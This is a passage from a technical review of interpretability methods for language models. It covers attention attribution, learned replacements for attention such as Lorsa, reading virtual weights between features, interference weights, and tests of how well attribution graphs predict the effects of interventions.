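Kamath and colleagues avoid the chains by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and linking only features in adjacent layers. Any edge between positions then passes through exactly one attention block. The amount that head $h$ contributes to it, its head loading, is

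$$a_s\,a_t\,A^h_{ij}\;\text{dec}_t^\top\,W^h_{OV}\,\text{dec}_s$$

for a source at position $j$ and a target at position $i$. The formula leaves out normalisation. If the gain is already merged into the weights, this doesn't affect the comparison between heads, since all the heads in a layer share one denominator at each position. The formula also uses the target's decoder vector, because they regard an SAE's encoder only as a tool for finding activations.

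In one attempt to add features for attention outputs to a transcoder graph, reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. The drawback of using residual stream SAEs is that edges again pass through the model's own MLPs.

### What the pairs explain

For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edge from "Sally" to the output. Their attention scores come from two kinds of interaction, one that favours any name and one that favours names of aunts and uncles. An earlier group of heads copies "Aunt" to the "Sally" token by pairing "first name" features with "title preceding name" features.

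To test this account, Kamath and colleagues changed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. Suppressing these features stopped the induction, and the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, but on fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. The account leaves out position, which a model would presumably need to choose between several aunts.

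On the World War II question, the important heads attend to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, B. They do this somewhat in any context, but more strongly when a feature at the end of the prompt indicates that a multiple-choice answer is due. Weakening the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C shifted the model's answer. The graph doesn't fully explain how 1945 was marked as correct, because error nodes hide the contributions from other tokens.

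A third case shows how the frozen graph can mislead. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, fairly generic noun features and some "banana" features on the "banana" token feed the features that lead to the answer, and differences between these sources do not explain why the answers differ. The answer depends on which heads carry the edges. One group attends to "banana" when the colour matches, and another does so when it doesn't. Raising one "red" feature and lowering one "yellow" feature in the queries of these heads was enough to change "Yes" to "No".

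The same heads distinguish 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign in either task that the model works out the right answer and then compares it with the one in the question.

Negative pairs can also decide an answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment with 129 two-choice questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. Adding a statement of harmful intent to each question reduced accuracy to 48.1%. "Harm detection" features on the key side interacted with a "refusal" feature on the query side and lowered the attention scores for the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. A graph with frozen attention would have no edge for this effect, because the feature acts by preventing attention from copying information.

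### Single heads across many texts

These labels describe what a head does on one prompt. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining a head's behaviour over a large set of texts. Luger and colleagues used it to re-examine the head that selects multiple-choice answers. None of the texts that activated this head most contained a multiple-choice question. The head also took part in classifying sentiment and following a dialogue between two speakers. In each case it copied content that the model had marked as relevant. The features that mark relevance are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix maps them close together. Luger and colleagues think the head probably has one general behaviour, though they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

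Other heads perform several unrelated functions. One early head, which an earlier study linked to measuring the width of a line of text, also connects the two tokens of a year such as 1776 and the pieces of long words. Pair attributions on single examples suggested that it handles all years from 1000 to 1999, but it attends strongly only for years up to 1986. An explanation that is correct for one prompt may therefore not describe the head's general behaviour.

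A third head tends to attend to the item that doesn't belong. Each of 185 sentences listed five cities as belonging to one country, but one of the cities was foreign. The country token attended most to the foreign city 98% of the time. In ordinary text, the same head attended from "Ivory" to an unrelated "a" in a passage about Zambia. An earlier head had written Zambian features at that "a", so the tokens alone could not explain the pattern. Replacing Ivory Coast with Zambia lowered the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

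Luger and colleagues see four obstacles to a full account of attention. Researchers still know little about what heads do in general, one head can have several jobs, one job may be spread over several heads, and even a head with a single job may compare many directions at once, which makes it hard to describe. Lin and Chanin (2026) report in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* that the tool covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, so researchers can now look for more examples in open models.

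### Learned replacements for attention

One response is to learn features for queries and keys directly. In November 2026, nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, described separate query and key transcoders for every layer of GPT-2. Each reads the normalised residual stream and rebuilds the queries or keys of all the layer's heads:

$$\hat q_{i,h} = b^Q_h + \sum_m a^Q_{i,m}\,u^Q_{m,h}, \qquad \hat k_{j,h} = b^K_h + \sum_n a^K_{j,n}\,u^K_{n,h}, \qquad \hat S_{ij}^h = \frac{\hat q_{i,h}\cdot\hat k_{j,h}}{8} .$$

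All the heads in a layer share the activations $a^Q$ and $a^K$, but each head has its own decoder vectors $u$. The 8 is the square root of GPT-2's head dimension, 64. About 10 to 20 features are active per token on each of the query and key sides, so a score splits into 100 to 400 pairs, plus bias terms, instead of thousands. The pair terms contain no normalisation denominator because the transcoders read the stream after normalisation. The denominator returns when a graph links an earlier feature to a query or key feature. To replace the whole model, nuppal adds transcoders for the values and the MLPs.

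An earlier post, *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, explains that training such transcoders to copy the queries and keys as accurately as possible wastes capacity, because much of the variation in attention scores is among low scores that the softmax turns into almost zero. The post proposes training on the attention pattern instead, then using a mask to find a smaller set of feature pairs.

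Other methods replace the whole attention layer. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, reported preliminary work on a layer of many simple heads trained to imitate the original. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed a similar design called Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

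$$z^h_i = \sum_{j\le i} A^h_{ij}\,(w^h_v\cdot x_j), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z^h_i\, w^h_o .$$

For Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of these heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with 64 active per token. They were about as interpretable as SAE features in an automated test of how well written descriptions predict activations, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties.

In Llama-3.1-8B, three Lorsa heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that fits all three.

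He and colleagues report that about 25% of the units they learned are spread over several of the model's original heads. A year later, Luger and colleagues say there is still no confirmed example of such spreading in a real language model. They apply a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. One of He and colleagues' examples, a unit that copies "you", is split almost evenly between two original heads, but each already performs induction on its own.

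Lorsa simplifies what a head copies much more than where it attends. In Pythia-160M, groups of 64 Lorsa heads share the same query and key weights. These weights have as many dimensions as the original model's, because performance dropped when He and colleagues made them smaller. Lorsa also keeps the softmax. Luger and colleagues point out that restricting each head to one output direction can also split a single behaviour into many parts. For example, He and colleagues list separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian.

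Researchers can already use this approach in attribution graphs. In *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced that Neuronpedia can combine Lorsa heads with transcoders for Qwen3-1.7B. Each attention node lists the query and key features that contributed most to its score. These features explain why a Lorsa head attends to a token, but the original model may do so for other reasons because Lorsa learns its own attention patterns.

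Another option is to train the model further so that most of its attention weights become exactly zero, as *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes. On average, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the original to account for 90% of the attribution between features. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the original. These simpler graphs describe the retrained model, whose heads may work differently from the original's.

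## Can the links between features be read from the weights alone?

An attribution graph describes one prompt, so finding out what a feature does in general could take a great many graphs. The direct link between two transcoder features seems to offer a shortcut. Apart from the source's activation and one normalisation denominator, it is a product of trained weights, which are the same on every prompt:

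$$V_{s\to t} = \text{enc}_t^\top\,\text{diag}(\gamma)\,C\,\text{dec}_s .$$

For a cross-layer feature, Ameisen and colleagues add up the decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to before the target's layer, then take the dot product of that sum with the target's encoder vector. Researchers usually call this fixed product the virtual weight, even though the full link on a prompt also includes the normalisation denominator.

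Dunefsky and colleagues said they used transcoders mainly in the hope of reading such products for all inputs. They tested this by trying to work out what a feature does without seeing any text. For a random feature in layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, they looked up the prompts that activated it most, but kept the words hidden. They used activations to identify which earlier features contributed, and "de-embeddings" to find out what those features respond to. A feature's de-embedding is the set of dot products of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary.

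In one case, the contributing features responded to semicolons, years, surnames and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature was active on semicolons between citations. When they uncovered the prompts, they found examples such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The weights were clearly informative here, but the researchers had used activations to choose which weights to read.

### The missing denominator

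On a real prompt, the direct link is $V_{s\to t}/\sigma_t$, where $\sigma_t$ is the normalisation denominator before the target's MLP at that token. Since $\sigma_t$ is positive, $V$ always has the same sign as the direct link. All sources at one position share the same $\sigma_t$, so sorting them by $V$ correctly ranks how much each adds to one target per unit of activation. The same holds for one source's links to several targets in the same layer.

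The sizes of virtual weights are not comparable across layers, tokens or prompts, because the normalisation denominator varies. For instance, the residual stream grows with depth, so the same virtual weight has less effect in a later layer.

Even the sign can be wrong if the calculation leaves out the gains. Suppose the decoder vector is $(1, 1)$, the encoder vector is $(1, -0.5)$ and the gains are $(0.5, 2)$. The plain dot product is 0.5, but with the gains it is $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$. The published formulas for virtual weights are plain dot products, so they apply to a transcoder that reads the normalised stream only if the encoder vector already includes the gains.

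The ranking also depends on each feature's scale. Doubling a feature's decoder vector while halving its encoder vector, bias and threshold leaves the transcoder's output unchanged but doubles all of the feature's outgoing virtual weights. Comparing source features therefore requires giving their decoder vectors a standard length or accounting for how active each feature typically is.

De-embeddings can also rank tokens in the wrong order, because they ignore that the normalisation layer scales each token's embedding separately. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings $(2, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, and a first-layer feature has the encoder vector $(1, 0)$. The dot products are 2 and 1. If the normalisation layer divides each embedding by its length, the dot products become 0.71 and 1, which reverses the ranking.

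### Normalising each feature separately

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, deal with the unknown denominator by applying the model's normalisation layer to each decoder vector separately, as though it were the whole residual stream. For example, they score the tokens that feature $i$ promotes as

$$\text{FinalNorm}(\text{dec}_i)\,W_U ,$$

where FinalNorm is the layer in front of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. They call this an approximation, because the model normalises the sum of all the contributions.

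In the running example, a target with the encoder vector $(1, 0.5)$ receives 0.6 from $A = (3,0)$ and 0.4 from $B = (0,4)$. If A and B were normalised separately, they would contribute 1.0 and 0.5, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1.0.

If A shrinks to $(0.3, 0)$, the true contributions are about 0.07 and 0.50, but separate normalisation still gives 1.0 and 0.5 because it discards the length of each vector. It can therefore rank the sources wrongly, whereas the plain product preserves their ranking. If all the vectors had the same length, separate normalisation would only multiply every score by the same constant.

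The normalisation denominator doesn't change which tokens a feature promotes most, because it scales all the token scores equally. Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if a softmax over its top 100 scores is concentrated on a few tokens. Only the softmax criterion depends on the denominator, because scaling up the scores makes the softmax sharper.

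As a check, they compared attention scores with and without separate normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.88 and 0.985. This supports their rankings of features but not the sizes of the scores. They did not compare the scores with ones calculated using the denominators from real text, because that would have meant running the model.

In the two Gemma 2 models studied, about a quarter of the sparse autoencoder features were semantic, with more in the early and late layers than in the middle. These models use the same matrix to embed input tokens and to score output tokens. Llama-3.1-8B uses separate matrices, and its share of semantic features rose from almost none in the first layers to over half in the last. Comparing encoder vectors with input embeddings gave the opposite trend. Early Llama features therefore seem to specialise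 in recognising input tokens, and late ones in predicting output tokens.

Liu and Deng then removed up to 100 semantic features in each of 16 layers across two models, testing each feature on the prompt that activated it most. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing a non-semantic feature at the same position changed that logit by 0.02 to 0.13. The effects are real, but the comparison favours the semantic features. It measures the semantic feature's own top token, and the non-semantic features had decoder vectors of similar length but not necessarily similar activations.

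### Links that never matter

A large virtual weight can also connect two unrelated features. The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than a transcoder has features, so the features' directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three unit vectors spread as far apart as possible in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so every pair has a dot product of −0.5, whatever the features mean. Large models have more dimensions, but they also have vastly more pairs of features.

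Interference weights are virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to a model's behaviour. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that avoiding these weights was the main reason for studying attribution graphs of single prompts.

Ameisen and colleagues found likely examples in their 18-layer model. A feature that promotes the names of games had many of its largest virtual weights to features with no clear connection to games. They then checked the links of 1,000 features from graphs of addition prompts on about 150 million tokens. Even among the largest positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that were never active together. Some of these links may matter on rarer text. Large negative weights are harder to judge, because a source feature that always switches its target off would also never be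 active with it.

One remedy is to weight each link by how often its two features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\;V_{s\to t},$$

where the averages run over many tokens. The name stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. If two features are never active together, the score is zero. Sorting the game feature's links this way made many more of them understandable.

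However, some tiny virtual weights received high scores, so the new ranking depends heavily on which features occur together. The score also misses inhibition, because $a_t$ is zero whenever the source switches the target off. The formula also omits the normalisation denominator, $\sigma_t$. To average the links as they occur on real text, one would replace $a_s$ with $a_s/\sigma_t$, which a program could record in the same pass over the data.

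### A one-layer model without normalisation

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied interference in a one-layer transformer without normalisation layers. With no normalisation denominator, a direct virtual weight is the exact link on every input. They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features to replace the MLP, then wrote out every virtual weight between tokens, positions, features and logits. This expanded the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights.

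The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", in which the final token "E" follows the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight directly from "IN" to the logits promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the output, it makes the prediction worse. The weight doesn't involve the transcoder, so poorly learned features cannot explain the problem.

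Turner and colleagues score virtual weights in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to the logit of token $j$, it is

$$\tfrac12\, w^2\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\right],$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the model gives to the token. Suppose the source always has an activation of 1. A weight of 4 to a token with a probability of one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much.

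Helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when the weight is deleted. It is negative if deleting the weight lowers the loss on average. Helpfulness measures a weight's value more directly than effectiveness does. Calculating it takes little compute for links whose target is a logit, but a lot for links whose target is a feature or an attention score.

The "utions" weight was about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness instead of size moved "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. Large weights can still be helpful, as with a feature for Chinese text whose largest weights were to the bytes that begin Chinese characters.

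Almost all of the most effective weights in the model were helpful. In each family of links, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate effectiveness, helpful and harmful weights were mixed. For example, sorting the links of a feature for French word endings by effectiveness ranked some confusing connections to Arabic script lower, but left other harmful weights among the useful ones.

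Deleting the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and deleting 85% raised it by about 0.07. But the remaining 15% is still about 50 million weights, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model.

Removing interference makes single features easier to read, but even a better filter would probably leave too many weights to read the whole model. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Just 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, but even that share would be about 8 million weights in a one-layer model. The estimate also ignores how deletions interact. Turner and colleagues therefore think the best approach is to find different units in which the model needs fewer links.

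### Where the heads look

For a link through one attention head, the product of the decoder vector, the head's output-value matrix and the encoder vector is again fixed. Attention weights and denominators are never negative, so the sign of this link is fixed too. However, a source can reach the same target through several heads. Suppose two heads give virtual weights of 2 and −1. Attention weights of 0.5 and 0.1 on one prompt give a total of 0.9, while 0.1 and 0.6 on another give −0.4. Whether this source promotes or suppresses the target therefore can't be determined without the attention weights.

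Ignoring attention can also make the direct weights misleading. One feature in the one-layer model is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of code that declare variables. Its largest positive direct weights come from token positions, and its weight from the newline token is small. But the position contributions through attention almost exactly cancel the direct ones. The feature becomes active when attention brings in evidence of code from earlier tokens, while negative direct weights keep it mostly inactive on other whitespace.

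The weights are more useful once a researcher knows which head to examine. Dunefsky and colleagues studied prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where GPT-2 Small should continue with a number above 37. They had to trace a prompt to find the relevant head, which is in layer 9 and feeds the MLP in layer 10. They then read the virtual weights through that head into the MLP's most variable transcoder features. The strongest weights came from features for two-digit numbers, although these numbers make up only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens. Each of the three most variable features responds to a range of years and promotes the years after it.

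Liu and Deng also try to predict attention from the weights. For each head in the next layer, they calculate query-key scores between all pairs of features, then apply a softmax as though each feature occupied its own token. They call a feature a query specialist if its ten best-matching features would receive over 95% of its attention in at least one head. This was true of 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B.

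These percentages are not forecasts of real attention. A real token carries many features at once, and softmax depends on the size of the scores, which separate normalisation sets artificially. The formula also omits the rotary position embeddings that both models use. Still, removing a query specialist typically changed the head's attention about 100 times as much as removing a comparison feature. The number of specialists in Gemma rises and falls every two layers, in step with the model's alternation between local and full attention. The number does not oscillate in Llama, which has no such alternation.

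### Addition

Global weights were readable in one larger case, the circuits that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add two numbers. Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with numbers from 0 to 99. They kept only the features active on at least ten prompts, examined the direct virtual weights between them, and found that most of the links made sense.

The restriction removed many of the unrelated features that could have caused interference. It also made each feature easy to describe, because a 100-by-100 grid can show every sum that activates it. The direct links examined don't pass through attention, and judging whether a link makes sense depends more on its sign and relative strength than on its exact size. But choosing the features required activations, and the map describes what the features do in addition problems, not in other text.

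Some features respond to one of the numbers being added, for example if it ends in 6 or is close to 30. These feed what Ameisen and colleagues call lookup-table features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. That feature promotes answers ending in 5, both directly and through features for the sum. Other features estimate the size of the answer. For 36 + 59, the model combines a final digit of 5 with an estimate of around 92 to reach 95. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last layers.

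The lookup-table features are there because the model cannot get from the two numbers to their sum in one step. With attention and denominators held fixed, a feature's preactivation $f$ is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$f(1{+}4) + f(2{+}3) = f(1{+}3) + f(2{+}4).$$

If a feature is active on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature that is active only when the sum is 5 therefore needs other features between it and the two numbers.

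## How well do the graphs predict the effect of changing a feature?

In Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition circuit for "calc: 36+59=", one path works out the final digit and another estimates the size of the answer. Weakening the features for a number ending in 6 should therefore disrupt the first path and spare the second. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by flipping the sign of those features in the real model. The features for "6 plus 9" and for a sum ending in 5 weakened, the features for a sum of around 92 stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The 8 is the final digit of 9+9. By the same logic, flipping the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

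All tests of the graphs' predictions involve changing a feature's activation in the original model, rerunning the model, and comparing the effects on later features and the output with those the graph implies. These tests are necessary because the local replacement model matches the original on the unchanged prompt however poor its transcoders are, so only a change can show whether the two models reach their results in the same way.

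### Changing a cross-layer feature

An ordinary transcoder feature writes to one MLP output, so an experimenter can add or subtract its decoder vector there. A cross-layer feature writes to several MLP outputs, and subtracting its decoder vector at each layer as the model runs can count the feature's effect twice.

Suppose a feature writes one unit to the layer 2 MLP output and one unit to the layer 3 MLP output. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP produces its unit because it reads the unit from layer 2, so subtracting the layer 2 unit also lowers the layer 3 output by one unit. If the experimenter subtracts the feature's layer 3 unit as well, the layer 3 output falls by two units, although the feature accounted for only one. The excess can grow over many layers.

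Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate in advance each MLP output in that range given the feature's new activation, and hold the outputs at those values. In the example, both outputs fall by exactly one unit. After the last layer in the range, the MLPs run normally, but attention patterns stay as they were on the unchanged prompt.

The drawback is that the MLPs inside the range cannot respond to the change. If the range ends at layer 5, for example, changing a layer 3 feature cannot have its usual effect on the MLP outputs of layers 4 and 5. If the range covers every layer, all the MLP outputs are fixed in advance and the experiment doesn't test how the model responds. But a range that ends early leaves out some of what the feature writes, so no single range captures a feature's whole effect.

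Iterative patching recomputes the transcoder features at each layer in the range, so one changed feature can change others. It then puts the resulting residual stream back into the model. This includes knock-on effects, but those inside the range come from the replacement model, and errors build up with repeated encoding and decoding of activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking edges because it changes less at once.

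### Direct edges and longer paths

When attention is frozen, a direct edge is, in their words, "nearly forced to be confirmed". Removing a source feature removes its decoder vector from the residual stream, and that change reaches the target's encoder vector through the same attention patterns that the graph used. If the patched range ends at the target's layer, the target's preactivation must change by the edge's value, apart from any change in the normalisation denominators. This follows from arithmetic, so it would also hold for a badly trained transcoder.

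The informative tests measure effects two or more steps from the changed feature. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a token. Inhibiting A lowers B automatically, but whether C and the token's probability also fall depends on how the model's own MLPs respond to the change. Lindsey and colleagues note that the prediction can fail because mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm a direct effect, or because an indirect effect in the graph may not exist in the original model. They regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence, because outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the experimenter patched the features.

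In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and answered "Austin". Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and the later "say Austin" features, but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. The model then named other state capitals. In a more demanding test, researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which a nonspecific disruption would be unlikely to produce. Some swaps to places that are not US states also worked, but needed larger activations.

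Connections can also distinguish features that look alike. An Anthropic update on the Transformer Circuits Thread describes two features that both promote "green". One connects to later features about green as a hexadecimal colour code, and the other to later features about colour names more generally. These connections suggested that only the colour-name feature should affect the answer to a question about the colour of grass. When the model was asked for the hex value of green, steering the hex-code feature negatively changed its answer from the code for green to the code for blue.

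The case studies are a lenient test. Ameisen and colleagues usually change whole groups of features, check only whether the effects go in the right direction, and report the range of layers that gives the largest effect. Such results are more convincing when compared with the effects of changing random features, as Hanna and Ameisen did in their study of how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" before a planned word such as "accountant". When a model had chosen correctly, they set the features for the planned word to zero. When it had chosen wrongly, they raised those features to five times their usual activation. Zeroing made a correct "an" less likely and boosting made it more likely, but neither had much effect when the right article was "a". Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but boosting them did not improve the choice.

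### Correlations across many features

To test the graphs more systematically, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. The influence score, which includes all paths through the graph, predicted these changes better than the direct edge to the output did, so the longer paths contain information about the model. The direct edge was a better predictor than the feature's activation.

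They then compared the influence that the graph assigned to one feature on another with the effect of removing the first feature. They used constrained patching from the first feature's layer to two layers later, and measured the change in the second feature's activation relative to its original value. The average Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72, where 1 means that the two rankings match exactly and 0 means that they are uncorrelated. Few pairs had a large influence but no effect, or a small influence but a large effect.

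This is a good result for a rough ranking, but it leaves a lot untested. Influence scores have no sign, so the comparison used absolute effects and could not detect cases where a feature inhibits a target that the graph shows it activating. A rank correlation also does not measure whether the predicted sizes are right. Some of the targets were in the patched layers, where direct effects are almost guaranteed.

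Neuronpedia reports that groups who reimplemented the method reproduced many of the original findings. Mazur and colleagues ran a similar correlation test on image generators, using an ordinary transcoder at each layer. For each of 86 graphs of FLUX.1[schnell], they took the 30 most influential features, removed them one at a time from the original model, and measured how the preactivations of the other 29 changed. They let the rest of the model, including its attention, respond freely, which makes their test harder in that respect.

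| Model | Graphs | Mean Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Language model (Ameisen and colleagues) | 20 | 0.72 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 0.68 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 0.55 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 0.62 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 0.58 |

Individual graphs varied widely around these averages, from 0.32 to 0.90 for FLUX.1[schnell]. Pairs with similar low or middling influence could differ in their effects by a factor of ten or more, while the strongest connections were more reliable. A graph's largest paths are therefore more trustworthy than the order of its weaker ones. The 86 graphs came from Mazur and colleagues' case studies, so they are not a random sample, although the pairs within each graph were not chosen for their results.

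The graphs also helped the researchers choose which features to change. In one experiment, they tried to override the colour that the model usually gives an object. Changing features picked from a graph succeeded more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing features that had merely been active at the same time. Annotators judged the images without knowing which method had produced them.

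### Errors that grow with depth

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They applied the same perturbation to it and to the original model, froze attention in both, and compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer. The perturbations included shifts in an upstream feature, in a random direction and along a feature's encoder vector. They consider shifts in an upstream feature the closest to what happens in normal use.

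One layer after the change, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Predicting no change would give an error of 1. When two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.8, the squared distance between them is $2 - 2 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ times their squared length, so differences in direction could account for all of this error.

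Prediction errors compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the response gets gradually less accurate, but its predicted size can become extremely inaccurate. Larger transcoders do slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, even though they reconstruct the MLP outputs more accurately.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation denominators explain why the predicted effect sizes are so inaccurate. In the original model, a change that lengthens the residual stream also increases the denominators, which would limit its effect, but the local replacement model keeps the old denominators. The comparison doesn't confirm this explanation, because it did not separate the effect of normalisation from errors in the transcoders. Freezing alone also doesn't explain why larger transcoders did worse, since the denominators were frozen for transcoders of every size.

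Ordinary transcoders predicted direction with similar accuracy. Their squared error was lower one layer after the change, but in the largest sets it grew slightly faster over several layers. The cross-layer design may help by allowing shorter paths, with fewer steps where errors can build up.

### Why steering needs large values

Setting a feature to zero often barely changes the output, so Ameisen and colleagues frequently had to set features to negative multiples of their original values. When they added a feature that was not active on the prompt, they often set its activation well above its typical level. They suspect that the features play the roles shown in the graph, but that the experiments capture only part of each mechanism.

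In the acronym graph, the group for "say _A" contains one feature, while the group for "say D_" contains six. Flipping the sign of the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the output "DAG", partly because the group is so small and partly because it acts through the later "say DA_" group. Setting the feature to −5 times its original value had a clear effect.

If the features an experimenter has found carry a quarter of some signal, setting them to zero leaves three quarters of it. Cancelling the whole signal requires setting them to −3 times their normal value, since $0.25 \times (-3) + 0.75 = 0$. The remaining three quarters might come from similar features outside the group, from the reconstruction error, or from layers outside the patched range.

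Strong steering makes an effect visible but weakens the test, because it moves the model far from the activations at which the graph's edges were computed. If a feature changes the answer only at −5, we learn that its direction can affect the output, but less about how much the feature contributed at its normal value.

### Reconstruction errors and inactive features

A prediction may be wrong because the denominators are frozen or because the learned features miss part of the computation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%, about twice that for the 18-layer model. Error nodes hold the missing part at its original value, so the graph cannot predict what follows if an intervention changes that part.

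In one extreme case, a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a macro that steals passwords, disguising the request with scrambled letters and erratic capitals. The model refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show how the model recognised the request. It does show the refusal features at the end of the prompt, but it can't be used to choose which earlier features to change. The text was unlike the transcoder's usual input, which may explain the large errors.

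A small contribution from error nodes does not guarantee accurate predictions, however. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs for text features, error nodes supplied about 4% of the explained part of the target's preactivation and features supplied 84%. For image features, the figures were 30% and 46%, yet the image graphs predicted the effects of removing features better. The two halves of the model differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

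Inactive features are a third source of error, because a graph normally leaves them out but an intervention can switch them on. This happened often in the TopK autoencoders that Li studied.

Lindsey and colleagues found a circuit in which an inactive feature matters even without an intervention. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku replies that it cannot find a record of him. A group of "can't answer" features promotes this reply. Features for the chat format activate the group by default, and features for unfamiliar names activate it further. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball". An ordinary graph of the Jordan prompt may leave out the "can't answer" features because they are inactive or weak, even though their suppression is part of why the model answers.

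The researchers found the circuit by comparing the two prompts and adding the relevant features to the graph of the Jordan prompt. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt was not enough to cause a refusal, and the other effects needed high intervention strengths. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues suggest searching for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on, which would not need a second prompt.

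### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error could give wrong predictions, because it might reach the right output in a different way. Another article on the Transformer Circuits Thread gives the absolute value function as an example. Two neurons can compute it exactly for each number, as $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$. But if the pair $(2, -3)$ is very common in the training data, a transcoder could learn one feature that reads this direction and writes $(2, 3)$. It would be right on that pair and use one active feature instead of two. If the input changes to $(1, -3)$, the true output is $(1, 3)$, but this feature scales both outputs down by the same factor and gives roughly $(1.7, 2.5)$.

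Cross-layer transcoders can also produce misleading graphs by skipping intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* uses a small handmade network that computes "exactly one of a and b is true, and exactly one of c and d is true". The first layer checks each pair, and the second combines the results. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly, but its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly and it used no second-layer features. Breaking the link between the layers stops the real network from computing the answer, but a graph of this transcoder contains no such link. Ordinary transcoders trained on the same network learned both steps.

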